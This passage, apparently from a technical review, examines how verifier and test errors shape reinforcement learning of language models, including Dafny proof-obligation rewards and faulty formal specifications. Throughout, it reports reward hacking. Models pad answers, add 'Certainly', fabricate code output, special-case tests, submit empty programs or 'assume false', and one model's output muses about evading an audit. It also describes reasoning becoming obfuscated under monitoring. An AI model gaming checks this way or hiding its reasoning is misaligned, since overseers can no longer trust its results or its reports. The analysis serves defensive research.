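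Even the exact reward can be a poor measure of what a developer wants. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their models on 80 decisions from five real sets of access rules. The model trained to pad had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward, but the margins of error overlap. Real rules often involve only a few features, so padding does little to lower the score. If two of four features decide a case, naming all four scores 0.67, the same as naming only one of the two.

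### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Several other studies conclude that a noisy check does little harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Let *J* be the share of right outputs that a check accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If the check accepts 80% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. A right output then gets 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under an exact check. As long as *J* is above zero, random mistakes mainly slow learning down. If *J* is below zero, wrong outputs get more reward on average, and training makes the model worse.

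Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of an inexact check by training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs while randomly reversing test results. The model trained on clean results scored 0.890 on new problems. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, 30% lowered it by about two, and 40% lowered it by much more. There were only 90 test problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so they don't claim a general tolerance threshold.

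Those figures come from a mild kind of noise, which reverses the results of every attempt at a problem together. With probability *p*, all the advantages change sign, and otherwise they stay the same. On average, training gets

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

so at 20% noise it still moves in the right direction, at 60% of full strength. Reversing the results of each attempt separately can rank a wrong program above a right one within the same group. At a rate of 10%, this kind of noise left the model at 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group reversals and 0.884 for clean results. Only two runs support the 0.863, but the direction fits the importance of ranking in the access-rule experiments.

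Random noise in a check gives a model nothing to exploit, because no feature of the model's output makes the check more likely to err. But when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter judge, a model that predicted whether the code would pass, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869.

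In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such repeated mistakes by training two small models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding deliberate mistakes to an exact check. Without the added mistakes, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Repeated false negatives only delayed learning. When the check rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format. Even a check that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning for longer. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating words.

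Repeated false positives had lasting effects. When the check accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it, so every attempt got full marks and accuracy stopped improving. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had begun to write Python code and make up its output, and one gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The damage therefore depends partly on the behaviour that comes with the rewarded word, since a model can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but these models were inventing code output instead of doing the arithmetic.

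A check with a lower error rate didn't always produce a better model. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Halving this range to cover only one side made the check stricter but the models less accurate. Using the exact check on every tenth step mostly fixed the cases where learning had stalled, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

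Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as the predictor that this study lacked. Selection error could predict the collapse only if some of the prepared outputs contained the word "python". Otherwise the check would make no mistakes on those outputs, and its selection error would be 0.

The evidence is mixed on whether random false negatives or random false positives do more harm. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a small difference in the other direction. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. The share of right attempts may explain some of the disagreement. If 20 attempts in 100 are right, 10% false negatives corrupt two rewards and 10% false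 positives corrupt eight. If 80 are right, these counts are reversed.

A check that measures the wrong thing harms training more than one that makes random errors. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about one billion parameters kept 91% of the possible gain on GSM8K in one run and 106% in another when 10% of its rewards were flipped at random. Rewarding answer format alone achieved about a third of the gain, although 97% of the answers were in the right format by the end.

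Real checks make repeated mistakes as well as random ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compared widely used programs for checking mathematical answers and found that their reliability varied by 41 points, mostly because they handle whitespace differently. A program that rejects an answer because of an extra space will do so every time, so the model can learn to leave the space out. It could also learn to exploit a repeated false positive.

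### Tests that accept wrong code

In programming, false positives usually come from tests that cover too few cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to write a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes the bug, and is graded by the project's tests.

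Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix on several inputs. For 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

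The attackers could see up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training couldn't. Without those lines, the stronger attacker's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be a valid alternative. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report gives rates of 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. The 49 tasks come from just two projects.

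Wrong patches have also ended up in training data unintentionally. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 attempts that its developers kept because the patches passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and found that 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged about a third of those, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. One patch made an exception for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checks. Another checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

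Adding tests can help, but the new tests need checking too. When a model wrote tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the *reference* fix. Using them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Running each new test on the reference fix identifies the faulty ones, and running it on the wrong patch shows whether it blocks that patch.

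Models can also exploit loopholes unrelated to test coverage. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement learning run, describes 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks. One public collection left the correct fix in the project's version history, where a model could look it up. Another included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The report also cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that models which learn to hack rewards in production coding tasks can then misbehave more widely, such as by sabotaging work.

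However, weak tests don't always harm training. Rajan makes no claim about how they affect it, and the most direct experiment found hardly any effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak tests with training on stronger ones, using short Python problems. False positives made up 8.82% of the attempts rewarded by the weak tests. Only about half of these were definitely wrong, because some of the stronger tests were faulty. Rajan reports that the two models differed by just 0.20 percentage points on new problems. The model trained on weak tests was rewarded for wrong programs but didn't learn to write more of them. Weak tests probably do more harm when a simple trick exploits them on many problems, as padding did with the access rules.

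### The case against rewarding written reasoning

Even an exact check of a written step doesn't show whether the step contributed to the answer. A model may reach its answer another way and write a plausible derivation for it. In the *StepCodeReasoner* example, the model assembled a wrong text from its pieces and then gave the correct one as its final answer, so the last step of its reasoning can't have produced that answer. The exact reward for access rules has the same limit, because it measures whether an explanation names the features on which the *rules* depend, not how the model chose those features.

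Rewarding the text may also make it less informative to people who read it to oversee the model. Arunkumar and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues (2025) saw reasoning become obfuscated under strong pressure from a model that read it. A model penalised for writing "I'll make an exception for the case in the test" could stop making the exception or just stop mentioning it. A check of the text alone would reward both equally.

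OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide its models' reasoning from automated graders. A grader without access to the reasoning can't reward a model for making that reasoning look better. Some indirect pressure on the reasoning remains, because outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces the whole output, including any reasoning that preceded a successful answer. Hiding the reasoning also rules out process supervision of prose.

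Supporters of step rewards consider that second drawback more serious. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding answers alone encourages models to guess and reinforces bad steps that happen to lead to right answers. Their method trains models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, with one document naming the director and another giving her birthplace. A step about her awards may be true, but it isn't part of the required evidence.

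The reward for the answer depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered correctly at a rate *x*₀ and wrongly at a rate *y*₀, the reward is *y*₀ for a right answer, 0 for an unnecessary "I don't know", and −*x*₀ for a wrong answer. A model that started with 60% right and 30% wrong would get 0.3 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one, so guessing has a positive expected reward only if the guess is right more than two-thirds of the time.

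FaithRL then adjusts the credit for each step. A verifier marks a step as supported if it uses only the required evidence. If the output did better than its group's average, supported steps get the full advantage and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. If the output did worse, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get the fraction α. With an advantage of +1.73 and α set to 0.2 for illustration, the step naming the director gets 1.73 and the remark about her awards gets 0.35. This discourages true but useless steps, which a solver would accept. As written, though, the rule also counts a step that uses no evidence as supported, so a model could add empty remarks without losing credit.

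Compared with earlier RLVR methods, FaithRL reduced wrong answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points and increased right ones by 1.6 on three sets of such questions. The result suggests that rewarding steps can help, but "faithful" here means supported by the required documents. A model that guessed the birthplace first and then cited the right documents would pass. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) presents a different method, also called FaithRL, that likewise judges what the reasoning says, using a PRM to score each sentence a small model writes.

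Testing whether reasoning matches the model's behaviour requires a different kind of reward. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a simulator predict how the model would answer if the question were changed. This comes closer to addressing the objection, because a simulator given a derivation invented after the fact would often mispredict the model's answers to the changed questions.

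The objection is much weaker when the step is part of the finished product. A function affects a program's output when the program runs, and a Lean command changes what remains to be proved, regardless of how the model arrived at them. TraceLift's planner is an intermediate case, because uplift measures whether the planner's text helps the executor but not whether the text reflects how the planner reached its plan.

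## Proof obligations as partial credit in program verification

A formal proof submitted with a program is part of the finished product, and a tool can check the whole proof. A *formal verifier* checks whether, for all inputs, a program satisfies a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. The temperature program that starts from 0 passes every test with a positive reading, but a verifier with the right specification would reject it.

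### From a program to proof obligations

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below searches a list of temperature readings `r` for the value `x`. It returns the position `i` of the first match, counting from 0, or the length of the list if there is no match.

```
1   method Find(r: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
2     ensures 0 <= i <= r.Length
3     ensures i < r.Length ==> r[i] == x
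4     ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> r[k] != x
5   {
6     i := 0;
7     while i < r.Length && r[i] != x
8       invariant 0 <= i <= r.Length
9       invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> r[k] != x
10      decreases r.Length - i
11    {
12      i := i + 1;
13    }
14  }
```

Lines 2 to 4 are *postconditions*, which must hold when the method returns. The result must lie between 0 and the length of the list, a result less than that length must be the position of `x`, and no earlier reading may equal `x`. A specification can also contain *preconditions*, which the caller must guarantee. If `Find` had the line `requires r.Length > 0`, every call to it would need a proof that the list isn't empty.

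Lines 8 to 10 are *proof annotations*, which help the verifier but don't change what the program does. A *loop invariant* is a claim that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. A *termination measure*, on line 10, is a quantity that must shrink on every pass and can't shrink forever, so the loop has to stop.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny translates a program and its annotations into logical conditions and passes them to a solver. Each separate claim is a *proof obligation*. For `Find`, following the list in Dafny's documentation, the main ones are:

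| What the solver must establish | Category |
|---|---|
| Every `r[…]` refers to a position inside the list | Safety |
| Lines 8 and 9 hold when `i` is 0 | Loop invariant |
| If they hold before a pass, they hold after it | Loop invariant |
| `r.Length - i` shrinks on every pass | Termination |
| Lines 2, 3 and 4 hold when the loop ends | Postcondition |

Because a loop could run any number of times, the verifier checks one arbitrary pass instead of running the loop. For everything after the loop, it assumes only that the invariants hold and the loop condition is false.

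This is why a correct program can fail verification. Without line 9, the solver finds a counterexample to line 4 in which both readings are 5, `x` is 5, and `i` is 1. Line 8 holds, and the loop has ended because `r[1]` is 5, but `r[0]` is also 5, which violates line 4. A real run would have stopped at position 0, but only line 9 rules this case out. The verifier therefore rejects the program and reports that it couldn't prove line 4.

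### Scoring a failed proof

A pass-or-fail reward gives 0 both to a correct program with one missing line and to a program that doesn't compile. On hard problems every attempt may fail, which makes all the group-relative advantages zero. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives partial credit to Dafny programs that build but don't verify. This separates the two programs, but not a nearly complete proof from one that has barely begun.

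*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer score from the verifier's error messages. It turns verified programs, including a search much like `Find`, into two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives the specification and correct code and writes the proof annotations. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the annotations.

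Their *obligation ratio* measures how much of the required proof succeeds. For each category *c*, let *N*<sub>c</sub> be the number of obligations the task requires and *e*<sub>c</sub> the number of failures the verifier reports. The share proved is

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

and the ratio is a weighted average over the categories that the task contains:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

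| Category | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Precondition | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariant | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a model writes `Find` without line 9, and the task requires three postconditions, one safety obligation and one termination obligation. One postcondition fails and everything else holds:

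$$\Omega = \frac{1.0\times\tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5\times 1 + 0.25\times 1}{1.0+0.5+0.25} \approx 0.81$$

Ma and colleagues fix the counts *N*<sub>c</sub> before the model starts. They run the verifier on the incomplete program that the model will receive and record which obligations it leaves unproved. This prevents the model from raising its share of proved obligations by adding trivial ones. If the counts came from the model's own program, a program that proves four of its five obligations would have a share of 0.80, and adding 15 copies of `invariant true`, which always holds, would raise this to 19/20, or 0.95.

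However, fixed counts can leave out the obligation that matters. In code generation, the incomplete program has no loops, so its list of obligations may contain no loop invariants. Suppose a model writes all of `Find` but puts `i := i + 2` on line 12, so the search skips every other reading. The verifier reports that a pass no longer preserves the invariants, but it assumes the invariants when it checks the three postconditions, so all three succeed. If the list omits the invariants, the wrong program gets a ratio of 1, while the correct program without line 9 gets 0.81.

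In one of the paper's logged attempts, an incorrect program got a higher obligation ratio than a correct one. The task was to find two numbers in an unsorted list that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted lists, yet it got a ratio of 1.0 despite four invariant errors. The model's later program was correct but lacked some annotations, and it got 0.67. The obligation ratio therefore has its own selection error, at least among failed proofs.

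### Hidden probes

A proof needs intermediate facts that the specification doesn't list. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. Each annotation in that proof becomes a *hidden probe*, a claim that the verifier must be able to prove from the model's own annotations.

Suppose a model repairing `Find` writes line 8 but not line 9. The environment inserts the claim from line 9 at the top of the loop as a separate assertion. Line 8 isn't enough to prove it, so the probe fails and lowers the ratio.

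Inserting the probe as another loop invariant would defeat its purpose, because the verifier would accept it without any help from the model. Line 9 holds at the start, when there are no earlier readings, and each pass preserves it because the loop continues only past readings that differ from `x`. When Ma and colleagues inserted probes as invariants in programs with deliberately empty annotations, most of the probes passed. Only about a third as many passed when they were inserted as separate assertions.

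They also discard any probe that the verifier can already prove without annotations, which removes about two-thirds of the candidates on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. This leaves most of the repair tasks there with no probes, so the probes mainly affect the harder tasks. None of the paper's comparisons removes only the probes, so it is unclear how much they contribute. The probes may also penalise an unfinished proof that takes a sound route different from the reference.

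### Altered specifications and assumed claims

A verifier checks a program against the specification it contains, and a model could cheat by changing that specification. If line 4 of `Find` were missing, a method that always returned `r.Length` would verify, even though it would report "not found" for every search. In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote the specifications itself, and rewarding it for passing the Dafny verifier led it to write weak ones that passed trivially.

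Ma and colleagues therefore audit every submission. A *specification check* extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The check allows changes to layout or comments but rejects a submission that drops a postcondition or adds a precondition.

A *proof check* looks for statements that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as Dafny's `assume`. `assume false` is the most powerful, because any conclusion follows from a false premise. The check allows such statements only where the original program already had them.

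The score combines the obligation ratio with the results of the audit. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$s = \Omega - 1\,[\text{specification altered}] - 3\,[\text{claim assumed}] + 2\,[\text{verified and passed the audit}]$$

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
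| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Claim assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

`Find` scores 3 as printed and 0.81 without line 9. A complete proof can score below 3 only in annotation repair, where it may fail some probes. Submitting nothing incurs a penalty because most early attempts score near zero, and without the penalty the models increasingly submitted nothing.

The audit changed the result in several logged attempts. One model submitted an essentially empty program, which the verifier accepted because it left nothing to prove. The ratio was 0.4, but the altered specification lowered the score to −0.6. Another model was given a specification that no program could satisfy and wrote `assume false`. The verifier accepted everything, but the score was −3. On the next turn, the model's output discussed whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

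The audit's main weakness is its proof check, which relies on a list of forbidden instructions and misses anything not on it. The specification check, by contrast, compares a submission with a known original. Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the rate later fell almost to zero. This drop shows that the model had almost stopped using the tricks the audit detects, but it doesn't rule out others.

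Each model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages, test the code and submit. Training scores only the best submission, subtracts a little for wasted turns, and gives every part of the attempt the same advantage. Ma and colleagues avoided rewarding each turn separately because their models then learned to pad attempts with extra turns.

Partial credit affects training less often than it appears to from the logs. In one repair attempt, four successive submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 3. Ma and colleagues say that a pass-or-fail reward would have given credit only to the last. But training used only the final score, so the attempt would have counted as a success under either reward. The graded score affects training when an attempt never reaches a complete proof.

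### A frozen proof specialist

Code generation requires writing both programs and proofs, and most models are much worse at writing proofs. Ma and colleagues therefore train one model on annotation repair and then freeze its weights. When another model submits a program during code generation, this *proof specialist* replaces the annotations with its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so a bad suggestion can't lower the score.

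In one sorting task, the submitted program scored 0. The specialist added the invariant that every element already placed is no larger than any element still to be placed. The program then passed verification and scored 3.

The specialist helped complete 165 of 1,589 attempts on held-out DafnyBench programs. It also corrects some of the misranking described above, because a correct program with missing annotations can now rank above a wrong one. However, the reported success rates are for the two models together, not for the code-writing model alone.

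### Where partial credit helps

The main experiments on DafnyBench train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of held-out programs that passed both the verifier and the audit. The pass-or-fail version used the same training set-up and had its own proof specialist for code generation.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
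| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

In code generation, the obligation-based reward led to 28 more verified programs, out of 124, than the pass-or-fail reward. Without the specialist, the obligation-based model still verified 88.7%, so the specialist explains only a small part of the difference. In annotation repair, the 1.5-point gap is two programs out of 129.

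Ma and colleagues attribute the gain in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, where a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on code generation and repair. The obligation ratio may be worse at distinguishing failed repairs from one another, since they all contain the same code and most repair tasks have no probes.

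It is also odd that the trained model did better at writing code and proof together than at writing the proof alone. One likely reason is that a model writing its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove. For example, one DafnyBench task asks for the square of a number. A program that adds up odd numbers in a loop needs invariants, but one that returns `n * n` needs none.

The absolute success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues tested each model on the held-out programs every five training steps and reported its best result. The comparison between rewards is fairer, since they did this for every training method, but they ran it only with the 35B model. Four smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gained 8 to 13 points in code generation, compared with 27 for the 35B model.

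Some of the skill carried over to another language. On programming problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the DafnyBench-trained model improved from 17.2% to 36.6% without having seen either in training. The share of its turns that the environment couldn't interpret also rose, from 51.0% to 70.4%, apparently because the model struggled with the syntax.

### A proof about a model of the patch

DafnyBench programs are self-contained, but most software work changes a large existing project. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications to the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The projects are written in ordinary Python, which the verifier can't check directly, so each task includes a smaller program in the verifier's own language that models how the fix should behave.

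One report concerns Django, a framework for building websites. If renaming a component doesn't change the name of its database table, Django shouldn't change the database. The formal version represents the old and new table names as whole numbers, and the database operations as a list. The list must be empty if the numbers are equal and non-empty otherwise. A program of a few lines can satisfy this specification without any of Django's code.

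The proof covers those few lines, not the patch to Django itself. Ma, Mikek and colleagues claim that a patch fixes the bug if it is equivalent to a verified program, but the equivalence is an assumption. For their reference solutions, they test the equivalence by running the verified program, or a Python translation of it, and the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. They also use language models to look for differences between the two.

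The benchmark also makes assumptions about existing functions that the fix calls but doesn't change. It replaces each one with an *axiom*, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof. In a task from the plotting library matplotlib, for instance, an axiom states that a function returns every point of a shape in order when set to keep them all. Random tests of the real function support the axiom but can't prove it.

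Ma and colleagues trained the 35B model on the verified programs alone, using Nagini, a verifier for Python with type declarations. They report that code generation improved from 56.3% to 100%, compared with 87.5% without the specialist, and annotation repair improved from 3.1% to 68.8%. The repair result is the best evidence that training can progress when almost every attempt fails, although they give no pass-or-fail comparison for it. Except for 100%, these percentages don't match whole numbers of tasks in the stated held-out sets of 109 and 58. They all fit a sample of 32, so the 100% may mean 32 out of 32.

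A further experiment required the model to write a verified Nagini program and a patch for the same bug. The program's score came from the verifier, and the patch's score came from the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. The reward was the sum of the two scores and didn't depend on whether the program and the patch agreed.

With the specialist, the share of attempts with a fully verified program rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed the withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These are the best results from different points in training. At the point where 72.5% of patches passed, 87.2% of programs were verified, so in at least 16 of the 109 tasks the model proved its program correct but submitted a patch that failed.

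It is unclear whether writing the proof helped with the patch. With the specialist, the shares of passing patches and proved specifications both rose steadily during training, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the two abilities improve together. Without the specialist, the share of passing patches showed no clear trend. But the best results with and without the specialist differ by only four patches, and they report no model trained on the patch score alone.

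The tests are also an imperfect measure of the patches. Ma, Mikek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, write patches for all 500 bugs, and 85.0% passed the withheld tests. Other models then tried to write new tests that the reference patch passed and the submitted patch failed. These tests lowered the pass rate to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the reference on some input. As in Rajan's audit of the same benchmark, some of these differences may be acceptable alternatives.

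A good specification can still help a model write the patch. When Claude Opus 4.8 received the benchmark's specification and a verifier, between 94.0% and 96.2% of its patches passed the withheld tests, depending on the verifier. When it was told only which files and functions to change, 88.2% passed, so the rest of the specification and the verifier added about seven points. But the models that wrote those specifications had seen the correct patch, which doesn't exist when a developer starts work on a new bug.

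## When the specification is wrong or too weak

A developer facing a new bug has to write the specification from a request in ordinary language. The verifier checks the program only against this specification, so if the specification differs from what the developer wanted, a valid proof can certify the wrong program.

Suppose a model has to write a Dafny method that returns the highest reading `m` in a non-empty list `r` of temperatures. A good postcondition requires that `m` is one of the readings and that no reading is higher. The table shows four ways to get the postcondition wrong.

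| Defect | Postcondition | A program that verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | `true` | Returns 0 |
| Incomplete | No reading is higher than `m` | Returns one more than the highest reading |
| Leaks the solution | `m == Highest(r)`, where the file already defines `Highest` | Calls `Highest(r)` |
| False to the intention | `m` is one of the readings, and no reading is further from zero | Returns −8 for −3, −8 and −5 |

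A vacuous specification accepts any program that runs safely and stops. An incomplete one excludes some wrong programs but not all. Both accept the correct program, so a reward based on either gives it the same score as the wrong programs they accept, which raises the reward's selection error. The last specification is worse because it accepts the wrong program and rejects the correct program, which returns −3.

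A specification that leaks the solution harms training because the model gets full reward for finding the helper, `Highest`, without any practice at writing the algorithm. The specification can still be accurate, and the program that calls `Highest` may be exactly what a user needs.

Preconditions can have the same defects. If the method had the line `requires r.Length > 100`, a verified program could do anything at all with a shorter list.

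### Training against weak specifications

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such specifications, using Dafny versions of programming exercises from the APPS collection. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. The thesis abstract gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they aren't success rates, because the reward includes partial credit for programs that only build.

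Tan then read the model's logged answers. In an exercise about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which verifies. Another exercise asked for the area of a farm that remains usable. Its specification included a helper function that computes *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value, so the model called the helper. The verifier worked correctly in both cases. Calling the helper was hardly a mistake by the model, since most programmers would also call a function that already does the job.

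The logs cover only five held-out exercises, too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts. The wider signs are that the verified answers were mostly very short and that the answers to all five exercises reached nearly their final form early in training. The exercises were also not safety-critical code, and someone writing a specification for a medical device would presumably require more than a non-negative result.

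To remove the bad tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one from 0 to 3 on difficulty, how faithfully its specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it leaked. This time he started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark, and 1,149 passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, only 196 passed. These counts only roughly indicate how many specifications were faulty, because some tasks were rejected for being too easy and the ratings are a model's judgment.

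On the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the first run, because the filtered run drew on more sources and required a different answer format. But lower scores would be expected if the first model had earned much of its reward from weak specifications. A larger model with 30 billion parameters, which could read the verifier's messages and had up to four attempts, did better. It verified 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% after.

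### Errors in released software

Professional specifications contain errors too. Cryspen, a verified-cryptography company, publishes a library called libcrux. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should withstand attack by quantum computers. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cryspen proves that this code doesn't crash and computes the right results.

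In February 2026, the security consultancy Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, a post reporting that two functions in libcrux's formal specification of ML-KEM had been wrong since August 2024.

One of them concerns rounding. ML-KEM shrinks numbers from 0 to 3,328 down to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, it multiplies by 3329, divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number:

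$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

A fraction can be rounded to the nearest whole number by adding half the denominator to the numerator, dividing, and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 (rounded down) and belongs in the opposite operation, where 3329 is the denominator. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The specification's formula and the correct one disagree on every input for four of the five values of *d* that Symbolic Software lists. Symbolic Software claims the same for the fifth, *d* = 11, but there the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

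The other faulty function adds polynomials in incompatible forms. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a special form for fast multiplication and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The encryption specification left out the conversion back, although the decryption specification, 30 lines further down, includes it.

The library's working code was correct in both places, so a proof comparing it with the specification should have failed and exposed the errors. But according to Symbolic Software, the build files set the proof tool to accept the relevant modules without checking them, while Cryspen's status page listed them as verified. The post's third finding was a false lemma, in another unchecked module, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

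Cryspen's account, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), appeared on the same day. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He stressed that parts of the library are unverified, that the repository documents which parts, and that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. His post responded to earlier bug reports and doesn't address the three findings, because Symbolic Software wrote its own post in reply to his. The two accounts conflict on whether the proofs ran. Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that turned on the checks for the module with the false lemma. If it read the build files correctly, Bhargavan's claim may still hold for code whose proofs did run, but the status page also listed code as verified when its proofs had not run.

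A clearer case of a valid proof of the wrong claim comes from HACL*, an older verified library that Bhargavan also worked on and whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Twice in nine years, its developers found bugs in the specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. Two such errors is a good record for 245,000 lines of verified source. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that connect the library to different kinds of computer.

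In libcrux, the working code followed the published standard even where the formal specification didn't, so running the proof would have revealed the difference. Training a model to satisfy the specification would remove this protection, because the model's code would no longer be an independent check on the specification. Given the faulty rounding formula, the model would earn full reward for code that expands 0 to 832 and none for code that follows the standard.

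### A correct theorem about part of a program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing in the code showed it had been verified, then had a Claude agent test the program with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered files.

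About 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two bugs elsewhere. One is in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which no theorem covered. It uses the file size in the archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program relies. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program reads a whole file into a 23-byte buffer. The release notes of 14 April list a fix (Lean, 2026).

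The post's title suggests that the proof failed, but both bugs lay outside what the agents had proved. The theorem was incomplete as a description of safe behaviour. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send a different kind. On its own it doesn't even require compression, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format that rule this out, but each one had to occur to somebody. (Proof tools can also be faulty in themselves: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that made a bogus proof appear checked.)

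### Rewarding stronger specifications

One remedy is to train models to write better specifications for existing programs. Since a reward for passing the verifier had led its model to write ever weaker ones, *Re:Form* adds a reward for matching or improving on a reference specification. Dafny has to prove two things:

- the new precondition allows every input that the reference allows;
- for those inputs, the new postcondition excludes every output that the reference excludes.

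Suppose the reference for the highest temperature requires only that no reading is higher than `m`. A specification that also requires `m` to be one of the readings would earn the reward, but `ensures true` would not. In training, this reward stopped the fall in quality, though slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier.

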